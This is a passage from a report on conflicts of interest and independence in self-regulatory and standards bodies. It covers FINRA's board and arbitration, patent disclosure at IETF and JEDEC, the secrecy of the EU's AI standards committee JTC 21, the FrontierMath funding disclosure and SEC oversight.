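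| Seat | Governors | How they get the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 13 | Appointment |
| Large firms (500 or more registered staff) | 3 | Election by firms |
| Mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Election by firms |
| Small firms (1 to 150) | 3 | Election by firms |
| Exchange floor, insurance-affiliated and fund-affiliated firms | 3 | Appointment |
| FINRA's chief executive | 1 | Office |

Reserving seats by firm size protects against pressure from any single member and against domination by the largest brokers. The three large-firm governors can't outvote the three from small firms, whose interests often differ because a new compliance rule costs a firm with ten brokers far more per head. The public majority protects against industry-wide pressure. If all 24 governors voted, the ten from the industry would need three more votes to win.

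A public governor is supposed to have no material ties to the firms FINRA regulates, but how well this rule protects independence depends on how "material" is defined. *Composition drift* happens when public governors come to have industry ties, so that the board still formally has a public majority but most of its members are no longer independent of the industry. For example, a governor might join the board of a company that owns a broker, or FINRA might begin to appoint people who recently left long careers in finance.

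The Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA) is a group of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers. Its *FINRA Governance Review* alleged that five sitting public governors, including the board's chairman, William Heyman, had links to the financial industry, as InvestmentNews recounted in *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors*. If those five had sided with the ten industry governors, the industry position would have had 15 of 24 votes. The other eight public governors had no alleged ties.

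That is a worst case. PIABA did not show that the five had voted with the industry, and its members have their own interest in a tougher FINRA. People who understand brokerage well enough to question FINRA's staff have often worked close to the industry. Still, three governors siding with the industry would be enough to swing a vote, and the by-laws do not limit how many public governors may be retired financiers. The board also fills the public seats itself, so a board that had moved toward the industry would choose its own successors.

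### Prosecutors, judges and the revolving door

FINRA's enforcement lawyers bring disciplinary cases before a panel chaired by a hearing officer from a separate office, usually with two members from the industry. A losing party can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee of industry and non-industry members. Committees of brokers can no longer stop a case from starting, as the NASD's district committees could.

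Many of FINRA's heaviest penalties never go through this process in full. Tierney (2024) found that most of its bars on individual brokers came from expedited proceedings, often because the broker had ignored a request for information. Barring brokers who refuse to answer makes sense because FINRA cannot subpoena them, but it leaves the public without a finding about what they did.

Staff can also make decisions with a future employer in mind. FINRA's procedural rules bar former officers from appearing before its adjudicators on behalf of others, and former employees from giving expert testimony for others in its proceedings, for a year after they leave. Neither rule stops examiners from taking jobs at firms they examined. People also move from firms to FINRA. Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, led work on financial crime at the broker Charles Schwab after nearly 18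 years at the FBI, according to Regulation Innovation's *From the FBI to FINRA* (2026). Such moves bring in expertise that a complete ban would keep out.

### Broker misconduct

A regulator freed from its members' control should be better at keeping dishonest brokers away from customers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) tested how well the system did this, using FINRA's public records on about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. The records list 23 kinds of disclosure, many of which don't establish misconduct, so the study counted only six, such as regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour.

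About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, rising to more than 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with records were repeat offenders. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm, place and time. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with records.

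Estimates of how common broker misconduct is depend on which disclosures a researcher counts. In *How Widespread and Predictable is Stock Broker Misconduct?*, McCann, Qin and Yan pointed out that two FINRA economists, Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin, had reached a much lower estimate from the same database. Both groups agreed that past records help predict future harm. In the FINRA economists' study, the 20% of brokers with the highest predicted risk accounted for more than 55% of the harm. FINRA therefore had the information to concentrate on a small group of brokers, many of whom were still working.

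Self-regulation alone cannot be blamed for this. Egan and colleagues found the same patterns among investment advisers registered with the SEC, whose budget does not come from member dues. About 84% of those advisers were also registered with FINRA, which weakens the comparison, but it gives no sign that direct government regulation did much better. Weak penalties or customers who never check a record can lead to a high rate of repeat misconduct even when the regulator is not captured.

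### Who picks the arbitrator

Customers who open a brokerage account almost always agree to settle disputes through arbitration run by FINRA. FINRA's computer draws a random list of possible arbitrators, and each side may strike some names and rank the rest. When one arbitrator is chosen from a list of ten, each side can strike up to four.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, examined about 5,000 disputes from 1998 to 2019 and estimated how generous each arbitrator was after allowing for the features of the case. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of what the customer had claimed, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, they would strike each other's favourites and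 end up near the middle. In some cases the researchers had the full random list of arbitrators, and in these, firms were better than customers at striking the ones who would have hurt them. The firms' advantage grew with their experience and shrank when the customer hired a specialist lawyer.

Their model adds a second effect, which is competition among arbitrators to be selected. Arbitrators earn money only when the parties pick them, and firms remember past awards while most customers do not, so every arbitrator has a reason to favor firms slightly. In the model, choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by an estimated $60,000, with about 40% of the gain coming from the end of this competition. Doubling arbitrators' pay, which had been proposed to help customers, would cut awards by an estimated $45,000 because being selected would become more valuable.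 These dollar figures depend on assumptions about what arbitrators privately think is fair. The 50% gap is firmer because it comes from the selection data.

In 2022 a judge in Fulton County, Georgia, threw out an arbitration award in favour of Wells Fargo after finding that the bank and its lawyer had manipulated the selection of arbitrators. FINRA's audit committee hired the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which found no evidence of an improper agreement with FINRA but recommended more transparency about how staff remove names from lists. FINRA promised to make those changes promptly. Georgia's Court of Appeals then reversed the judge, finding no sign of a secret agreement or of manipulation by the bank. But Egan and colleagues' results don't depend on anyone cheating. Even with a neutral computer and honest staff, the selection can favour one side if it knows far more about the names on the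 list.

### Deleting complaints

Arbitrators also decide whether a broker may have a customer's complaint removed from BrokerCheck, the public database that investors use to look up brokers. FINRA calls this *expungement*. It has a fair purpose, because anyone can file a false complaint and the database publishes many unverified allegations.

*Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) examined 6,660 expungement requests made between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to face new misconduct allegations. If the deleted complaints had mostly been false, these brokers should have faced new allegations at close to the average rate.

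That comparison can't show whether deletion itself changes behaviour, so Honigsberg and Jacob used the random lists again. Some brokers drew a lenient list of possible arbitrators and others a strict one, regardless of their conduct. Among brokers whose result depended on the list they drew, those who won expungement later had about 0.31 more years with new or deleted allegations than those who lost. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firms. Much of the increase in years with allegations came from further expungements, and the estimate applies only to borderline cases.

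In the expungement procedure, a broker could file a claim against their own firm without naming the customer, and the firm often had no reason to resist. No arbitrator could fix this weakness. InvestmentNews' *Securities lawyers call on Finra to halt expungement process* reported that PIABA's foundation counted 59 of these cases in 2015 and 545 in 2018. The success rate fell from 93% to 81%, but this helped little because the number of complaints at stake had grown so much.

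FINRA tightened the rules in October 2023. Three specially trained arbitrators, drawn at random with no strikes by the parties, must now agree unanimously before a broker wins this kind of case, and state regulators may attend and object. Egan and colleagues' model supports a similar approach for ordinary disputes, where the parties still choose the arbitrators. The change followed well over a decade of criticism from investors' lawyers, state regulators and senators, which is a long delay for a board with a public majority.

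### The complaint from the other side

Brokers often make the opposite accusation, that FINRA answers to nobody they can influence. Firms elect seven of its about two dozen governors and can't dismiss its staff. Before 2007 each NASD member had an equal vote for the board, regardless of size. Members gave that up in the merger, and the NASD paid each of them $35,000 when it went through. Ten years later FINRA asked firms how it could engage with them better but ruled out discussion of the board's make-up, which BrokeAndBroker's *Mean Spirited FINRA Must Respect Membership Median* criticizes. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that leaving FINRA isn't a practical option either. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to the publication's earlier argument that such bodies should be abolished because they are opaque and unaccountable.

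The firms are right about the facts, but most of what they describe is the safeguard working. Before 1996, the NASD's members could control its staff, which led to the 1990 committee meeting. The firms' stronger complaint is about openness. A public majority elected by neither the firms nor investors has to explain itself to few people.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but argues from financial history that they cannot replace public oversight. The Nasdaq scandal supports that view, since two professors, newspaper reporters and government investigators with subpoenas exposed a practice that the NASD had known about for four years. The argument also bears on AI regulation, where Fortune (2026) reports growing support for a FINRA-style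 body.

FINRA's latest changes respond more to the brokers than to critics like Steele. In March 2025 it opened a broad review of its rules and asked firms which ones had become outdated or needlessly costly. That September its board voted to replace a rule requiring customers who day-trade often to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. Brokers earn more when customers trade more, which is a reason to suspect the change, but many small investors also wanted the rule gone because it shut them out. FINRA can test the change by checking whether those customers lose more money once the limit is gone, using trading records it already collects.

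## Disclosure and recusal

PIABA knew about the other posts held by five of FINRA's public governors, so it could question whether they were independent. Other safeguards also depend on disclosure. Outsiders cannot check a funding cap without knowing who pays, or a limit of one vote per company without knowing where the voters work. Standards bodies can disclose four kinds of information, and each lets outsiders check something different.

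| What the body discloses | What an outsider can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Payers and amounts | Whether decisions tend to favour those who pay most | What the payers asked for |
| Participants' affiliations | Whether several speakers or voters work for one firm | Consultants' clients, unless the rule covers them |
| Patents | Whether a design would oblige its users to pay someone in the room | Whether the patent is valid, and patents held by firms that stayed away |
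| Proceedings, such as drafts, minutes and votes | Whether the body had a position, changed it and gave a sound reason | Private conversations |

An outsider needs the proceedings to answer the first three of the four questions about an episode: what position the body held earlier, how that position changed, and why. The other kinds of disclosure mostly help to explain a change that someone has already found.

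### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to its new, very hard problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch then updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which it had not mentioned before.

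Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark did not know that OpenAI was funding it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director at the time, wrote in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was funding the work, but it had not told all of them or named the lab. Besiroglu called this a mistake and thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors.

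OpenAI's funding also gave it more than a mention in the paper. Epoch explained later that month that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had both the questions and the solutions. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on them. Readers who saw the 25% score in December were therefore relying on a promise they didn't know about.

Epoch promised to be more open about funding and data access in future projects. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much worse on those than on the rest, Epoch would have reason to suspect that the model had learned the other answers in training. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had published a much higher score, but it had tested an earlier version with more computing power on a smaller set of problems, so the gap is not evidence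 of cheating. Epoch's willingness to publish a much lower score than its customer had is some evidence that it was independent.

### When disclosure changes nothing

Naming OpenAI gave readers a reason to be careful with the score, but OpenAI still had the answers, and only the held-out problems limited how it could use them. Committees have the same problem, because a vote counts equally whether or not people know who pays the voter. In the IEEE's 802.20 group, the disputed design would have passed even without the consultants who had hidden their ties to Qualcomm. Disclosure changes a result only if someone who can act on it reads it, such as a chair who may discount repeated arguments.

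Disclosure can also make bad advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could study the jar up close sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers paid for high guesses exaggerated more when they knew the volunteers would be told about their incentive, perhaps because they felt the warning freed them to do so. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not enough, and guessed less accurately than volunteers who had received no warning.

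Unlike the participants in that experiment, members of a standards committee know each other, can check an engineer's calculations, and often hear from a rival firm with the opposite incentive. These differences should help, so the experiment's result applies best to a narrow subject on which only one firm has the data.

*Recusal* means standing aside from a decision in which one has an interest, whereas disclosure only warns others of that interest. Recusal can deprive the body of expertise, since the person who leaves may know the subject best. It works only if it covers every step at which someone could influence the result, including drafting.

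### The boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a code for boilers and pressure vessels, and 46 US states had adopted parts of it by the early 1980s. A heating boiler can explode if it runs low on water, so the code required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, the window that shows the water level. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a much smaller firm, sold one with a time delay, so that brief movements of the water would not shut the boiler down. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won an important M&M customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

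John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. James and other M&M executives met the subcommittee's chair, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and they planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff could include a delay. M&M sent the letter, and ASME's staff passed it to Hardin to answer. ASME's procedures let a chair reply alone if the reply counted as "unofficial", so the rest of the subcommittee did not review his reply.

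Hardin's answer went out on ASME's letterhead in April 1971. He wrote that the device should act immediately, and that with a delay there was no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. He ignored the obvious solution of mounting a delayed device higher, so that it would still cut off the fuel before the water fell too far. M&M's sales staff used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

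Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer in 1972 and asked ASME to correct it. By then James chaired the subcommittee. He stayed out of its discussion of the complaint but later helped draft a key sentence in the reply. The subcommittee stood by the intent of the first letter, although ASME now acknowledged that the code did not forbid time delays. Customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for their salvage value.

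In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law by six votes to three because Hardin and James had acted with its apparent authority, even though ASME had gained nothing. Justice Blackmun reasoned that a body exposed to such claims would have a strong incentive to police the people who act in its name. ASME has since required at least five people, rather than two, to review an interpretation, and it publishes the results.

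Independence failed here when judged by the four questions. The code's text set out the earlier position, the letter departed from it in M&M's interest, and the reason given did not hold up when examined. Disclosing affiliations would have helped little, because James's employer was already known, but outsiders could not see that Hardin had helped to prepare the question he later answered. James's partial recusal in 1972 also failed, because he returned for the drafting.

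### Patents at the IETF and JEDEC

A firm can also profit from a standard by owning a patent on something the standard requires. If the committee knows about the patent in time, it can choose another design or ask for licence terms. Once manufacturers have built factories around the design, switching is expensive, so the patent owner can charge more for a licence.

RFC 8179 (Bradner and Contreras, 2017) requires IETF contributors to disclose any patent or application that covers their contribution, if they or their employer own it and they "reasonably and personally" know of it. This includes what a person in their job would be expected to know, so a company can't avoid disclosure by keeping its engineers ignorant, but nobody has to search for patents. Participants who try to influence discussion of someone else's contribution have the same duty. Those who can't disclose must stay out of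 that piece of work, which is a form of recusal.

The IETF publishes patent disclosures but does not judge whether a patent is valid or covers the standard. It asks for licence terms but does not require them, and each working group decides whether to go ahead. A firm does not have to list its patents if it promises everyone a free licence. People who only read the mailing list do not have to disclose anything.

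JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, had a much vaguer disclosure rule in the 1990s. Rambus, a California company that designs and licenses memory technology, filed a broad patent application in 1990. It began attending JEDEC's memory committee at the end of 1991 and formally left in 1996. During that time, it amended its applications to cover features the committee was discussing. It told the committee about one patent, which did not cover the features later in dispute. JEDEC published a standard for SDRAM, a new type of memory, in 1993 and one for DDR, a faster version, in 2000. Rambus then began suing manufacturers for infringement.

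The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Rambus in 2002. An FTC administrative judge dismissed it, partly on the grounds that the alternatives to Rambus's technology were inferior and JEDEC would probably have chosen it anyway. In 2006 the commissioners unanimously reversed the judge and found that Rambus had deceived the committee and unlawfully gained a monopoly over four technologies. They later capped its royalties at 0.25% for SDRAM and 0.5% for DDR for three years, and at zero after that.

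The federal appeals court in Washington set aside the FTC's decision against Rambus in April 2008. The FTC had argued that if Rambus had been honest, JEDEC would have either picked other technologies or demanded a promise of reasonable royalties. The court held that losing the chance to demand that promise was not an antitrust violation, because deceiving buyers into paying more does not in itself shut out competitors. The FTC's case failed because it could not establish that JEDEC would have picked other technologies. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2009.

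The court also doubted that JEDEC's rules had clearly required Rambus to disclose its plans for future claims. In 2003, another appeals court had criticized JEDEC's policy for "a staggering lack of defining details." This vagueness is the more useful lesson for a standards body, which can define its terms but can't change antitrust law. RFC 8179 settles most of the points disputed in the Rambus litigation, including whether the duty to disclose covers patent applications and whose knowledge triggers it.

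A better disclosure rule would still not have settled whether the design was the best one. Rambus pointed out that JEDEC kept using its technologies in the next generation of chips, after the lawsuits had made the patents well known. The FTC replied that manufacturers were locked in by then. JEDEC's continued use fits both explanations, so members have to disclose their patents before the standards body chooses a design.

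### Open and closed proceedings

Anyone can read the IETF's mailing lists, drafts and meeting minutes. When the chairs of the TLS group gave no tally for their second working group last call on pure ML-KEM, outsiders could count the messages. The FASB debates and votes in open meetings and publishes the letters it receives. Neither practice prevents private lobbying, but both let critics compare a body's decisions with the public arguments made to it.

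JTC 21, the committee writing the standards for the EU's AI Act, does not publish its minutes or a list of its members. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations that take part. A code of conduct, read out at every meeting, also has individuals promise to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants", a phrase critics often quote. The European Commission noted in a reply to the European Ombudsman that the full clause applies only to information that is not in the official minutes, and that it allows disclosure with consent. Since the minutes are not public, these limits make little difference to outsiders.

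JTC 21 makes some information public. It has a website, and in late 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published an overview of several dozen projects, which he described as highly unusual for a standards committee. Anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national standards organisation. A trade union representative leads the group that produces a public newsletter, but ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers to their national organisation for details because all ongoing projects are confidential.

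*Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, drew on interviews with more than ten people active in AI standards. One unnamed expert said that large American technology companies had pushed the committee JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. After an argument that delayed the work by more than a year, the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary.

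The Commission also found the international standard unsuitable because it addresses risks to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety or rights. The committee seems to have resisted the pressure, judging by the result, but the account of who applied it and how depends on anonymous sources. The minutes might confirm that account or show that the companies had a reasonable argument.

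Secrecy has mattered more since the request for a small group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC, the working groups would then receive those drafts "for information and final comments". Fewer people now shape the text, and the public doesn't know who employs them.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Without an official list, Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles. It identified 143 people:

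| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. Most European companies had one.

The count relies on what people wrote about themselves, and the group could not confirm every name, though several insiders thought the list looked accurate. Consultants could easily be more likely than officials to mention the committee online, because they use LinkedIn to find clients and officials mostly don't, though the group saw no reason to expect such a bias. A firm that wanted to hide its influence would prefer representatives who kept quiet about their role, which would bias the count the other way.

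The list is also incomplete. The Commission counted more than 200 registered experts at the time. If there were exactly 200 and all 143 names were correct, between 39% and 68% of the experts came from corporations and consultancies, depending on how many of the missing 57 did.

Official figures leave it unclear whether industry has a majority of the experts in JTC 21. In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that it still did. JTC 21's group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire that March, and the Commission later reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login.

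Both claims could be true, depending on how one counts consultants. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's list had described themselves as independent, the corporate share in its data would be only 38%. JTC 21 has no public declaration like the one the IEEE required of consultants in 802.20. Its members' list records only the national organisation that appointed each expert, so even the Commission, which can read it, can't tell who employs them.

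One long-serving expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands with very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". A firm with offices in several countries can join the national committee in each, and speakers in meetings are identified only by name and country. The story is anonymous and may be exaggerated, but a list of participants' employers would let anyone check it.

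### Privacy, copyright and commercial interests

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cited data protection and copyright as the reasons for withholding the minutes and the list. It added that anyone interested could register with a national organisation and ask to take part. That can be slow, as one expert from a non-profit told the campaigners that it took nine months to get access to documents.

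Privacy is some reason to withhold experts' names, which are personal data, but a standards body could still publish the number of experts from each employer. Some national organisations already go further. Corporate Europe Observatory found published member lists for the AI committees in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which have similar data protection laws. Industry held more than half the places on each committee, and two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

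Copyright is a better reason for withholding drafts. CEN and CENELEC's national members sell the finished standards, and free drafts could cost them sales. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described this as a duty to protect commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. Copyright does little to justify secrecy about the drafters' employers, since disclosing them would not reduce sales.

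The campaigners also wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with much of the expertise the committee needs. This is a good argument against compulsory recusal, since JTC 21 could hardly write a workable standard without those companies. But the objection does not apply to disclosure, because the companies' employees could stay as long as they named their employer.

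### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that JTC 21 would have to make broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect several documents, including a list of the members and their employers.

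The Commission answered in February 2026 that it monitored the work closely. Seven of its officials had registered as observers, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. These officials can see proceedings that the public can't, but they don't have the employers' names either, so they can't replace public scrutiny of who is speaking for whom.

In April the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards, not on whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission had taken the lack of a ruling on that question as support for its own position.

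Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, reviews their standards in substance before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed the importance of transparency in drafting measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law, and made several suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced her request for more transparency.

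An ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission does not run CEN or CENELEC, which are private organisations. The Commission's main leverage is that it requests the standards, helps fund the system and can refuse to accept the results. A change in the law would be more direct. Adach (2026), writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed replacing the EU's standardisation law with one that includes new transparency requirements. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree. JTC 21's most delayed drafts were due by the end of 2026, so a new law would probably come too late to open up the meetings that produced them.

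## Review by governments, courts and appeal panels

The European Commission can refuse JTC 21's standards. This is a form of *outside review*, in which a government, court or appeal panel can reject or change a body's decision. The appeals over ML-KEM at the IETF and the formal objections at W3C are not outside review, because people who hold posts in the same body decide them.

| Form of review | Example | What the reviewer can do | When it acts |
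|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | SEC over FINRA's rules | Approve, reject or rewrite a rule | Usually before the rule takes effect |
| Recognition | SEC over the FASB | Override a standard, or stop recognising the body | At any time |
| Acceptance or replacement | European Commission over harmonised standards | Refuse a standard, or write its own | After the body has finished the standard |
| Antitrust suit | US courts over private bodies | Award damages or forbid a practice | After someone suffers harm and sues |

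A reviewer can stop a weak rule that every member wants, which a funding cap or voting limit cannot do. Review is therefore the main candidate for protecting standards bodies against industry-wide pressure.

### What the SEC can do to FINRA and the FASB

FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them, invites comments and must approve any that are consistent with securities law. If the SEC misses its final deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. A minor change that FINRA labels "non-controversial" takes effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend it within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Firms and brokers that FINRA has punished can ask the SEC to review the case, but only after using FINRA's own appeals.

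The SEC's *Commission Statement of Policy Reaffirming the Status of the FASB* (2003) recognised all of the FASB's standards as "generally accepted", and the SEC does not approve them individually. To be recognised under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a standards body must be private, rely on the compulsory fee and decide by majority vote, and most of its trustees must have had no tie to an audit firm for at least two years.

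The SEC kept the power to write accounting rules itself, and the Act does not limit how many standard-setting bodies it may recognise. The SEC expects the FASB's parent to give it notice of planned appointments and consider its views on them. It promised not to dictate the result of any project as long as the FASB's conclusions protect investors, but the SEC decides whether they do. A threat to override a single standard is more credible than a threat to withdraw recognition, because withdrawal would leave thousands of companies without a rulebook.

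### Why members prefer a lenient regulator

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that cares only about its members, brokers who can cheat their customers. The SRO chooses how often to investigate and how heavily to punish, and brokers then compete for customers by offering contracts. The SRO investigates less often than customers would like, which gives brokers market power even though they compete.

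A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a broker manages an account that gains $100 half the time and nothing otherwise. Only the broker sees the result, so a dishonest one can keep the gain and report none. The SRO investigates some reports of no gain, and customers pay $40 for each investigation. A broker caught lying must hand over the $100 and earns nothing. Running an account costs the broker $10.

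If the SRO investigates 20% of the reports, a broker who steals gets away with it 80% of the time, so stealing is worth $80 on average. Customers therefore have to pay $80 on each reported gain to keep the broker honest, which is $40 per account on average because half of the accounts gain. Competition can't push the fee down, because customers would know that a rival charging $50 would do better by stealing. If the SRO investigated 80% of the reports, the necessary fee would fall to $20, or $10 per account, which just covers the broker's costs.

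| Reports investigated | Average fee | Cost of investigations | Customer keeps | Broker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $40 | $4 | $6 | $30 |
| 60% | $20 | $12 | $18 | $10 |
| 80% | $10 | $16 | $24 | $0 |

Customers do best at a rate of 80%. The SRO, acting for brokers, picks the lowest rate at which customers still open accounts. If customers could earn $6 elsewhere, that rate is 20%. No broker steals in any row of the table, because the fee is always just high enough to prevent it. An SRO can therefore point to very little fraud while its leniency costs customers a lot of money.

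Now suppose the government would take over if that left customers better off. Its investigations would cost $55 each because it knows the trade less well, and it would investigate 80% of the reports, leaving customers with $18. The SRO can prevent the takeover by raising its own rate to 60%, which also leaves customers with $18 and still earns brokers a profit. DeMarzo and colleagues reached the same result in general form, with the SRO enforcing just enough to pre-empt the government, which never has to investigate anybody.

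The threat of a government takeover depends on the government's competence. If its investigations cost $85 each, a takeover would leave customers with only $6, and the self-regulatory organization (SRO) could safely stay at 20%.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested the model in a laboratory and confirmed its predictions, including that a government less efficient than the SRO can still offset most of the brokers' market power. The NASD's record also fits the model, since it brought far more cases against its larger firms after the SEC began making inquiries.

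The model leaves out several things that matter for real bodies. Its SRO cares only about brokers, whereas FINRA's board has a public majority and presumably cares about others too. The government in the model wants what customers want, which real governments may not. Customers in the model know how strict the SRO is and bear all the harm themselves. Where the harm falls on outsiders, as with an unsafe AI system, customers might be as happy with lax enforcement as the firms are. The model is also about policing fraud, which everyone agrees is wrong, whereas members of a standards body often disagree about what the rule should be.

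Strict enforcement by a self-regulatory organization (SRO) isn't always good for customers. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that an SRO's investigations can leave customers worse off by crowding out the penalty customers impose when they avoid firms with a bad reputation.

### Why a private regulator needs a public one

In the United States the Constitution also limits how much power a private regulator can have. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the trade. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a federal agency had the final say. Under what lawyers call the *private nondelegation doctrine*, a private body may help regulate others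 but must remain subordinate to a public agency.

Recent cases have depended on how much control a government agency has over the private body. In November 2022, a federal appeals court held that Congress had given a private horse-racing authority too much power, because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the authority's rules only if they conflicted with the law, and could not change them. The next month, Congress gave the FTC the power to change them. In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help calculate the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies, because the company advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decisions.

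Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, brought the main court challenge to FINRA. FINRA had ordered Alpine to stop certain practices, and in 2023 it began an expedited proceeding to expel the firm for disobeying that order. Under the rules at the time, an expulsion took effect even if the firm asked the SEC to review it.

On 22 November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, granted Alpine part of the relief it sought. In an opinion by Judge Millett, the court held that Alpine would probably win its private nondelegation claim, because expulsion would shut it out of the whole industry before the SEC had considered the merits. FINRA may not expel Alpine until the SEC has fully reviewed the decision or the deadline to request review has passed, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024) explains.

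The court granted Alpine only a preliminary injunction against expulsion, so FINRA could continue with its hearing. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) points out that the judges did not decide Alpine's main constitutional challenges. Judge Walker, who dissented in part, thought review after the fact was not enough.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 June 2025. The Justice Department had called it an "especially poor vehicle" for the constitutional questions because Alpine had already won relief on another ground, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). The case went back to the district court.

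FINRA changed its rules the same day. Its filing, in the Federal Register (2025), postpones every contested expulsion until the SEC has finished its review, including expulsions after a full disciplinary hearing, which the court had not addressed. The delay also applies to cancelled memberships, but not to firms that never contest their case. FINRA labelled the change non-controversial, so it took effect without prior approval. A second notice in the Federal Register (2025) that month proposed changes to the procedures for suspensions, bars and cease-and-desist orders.

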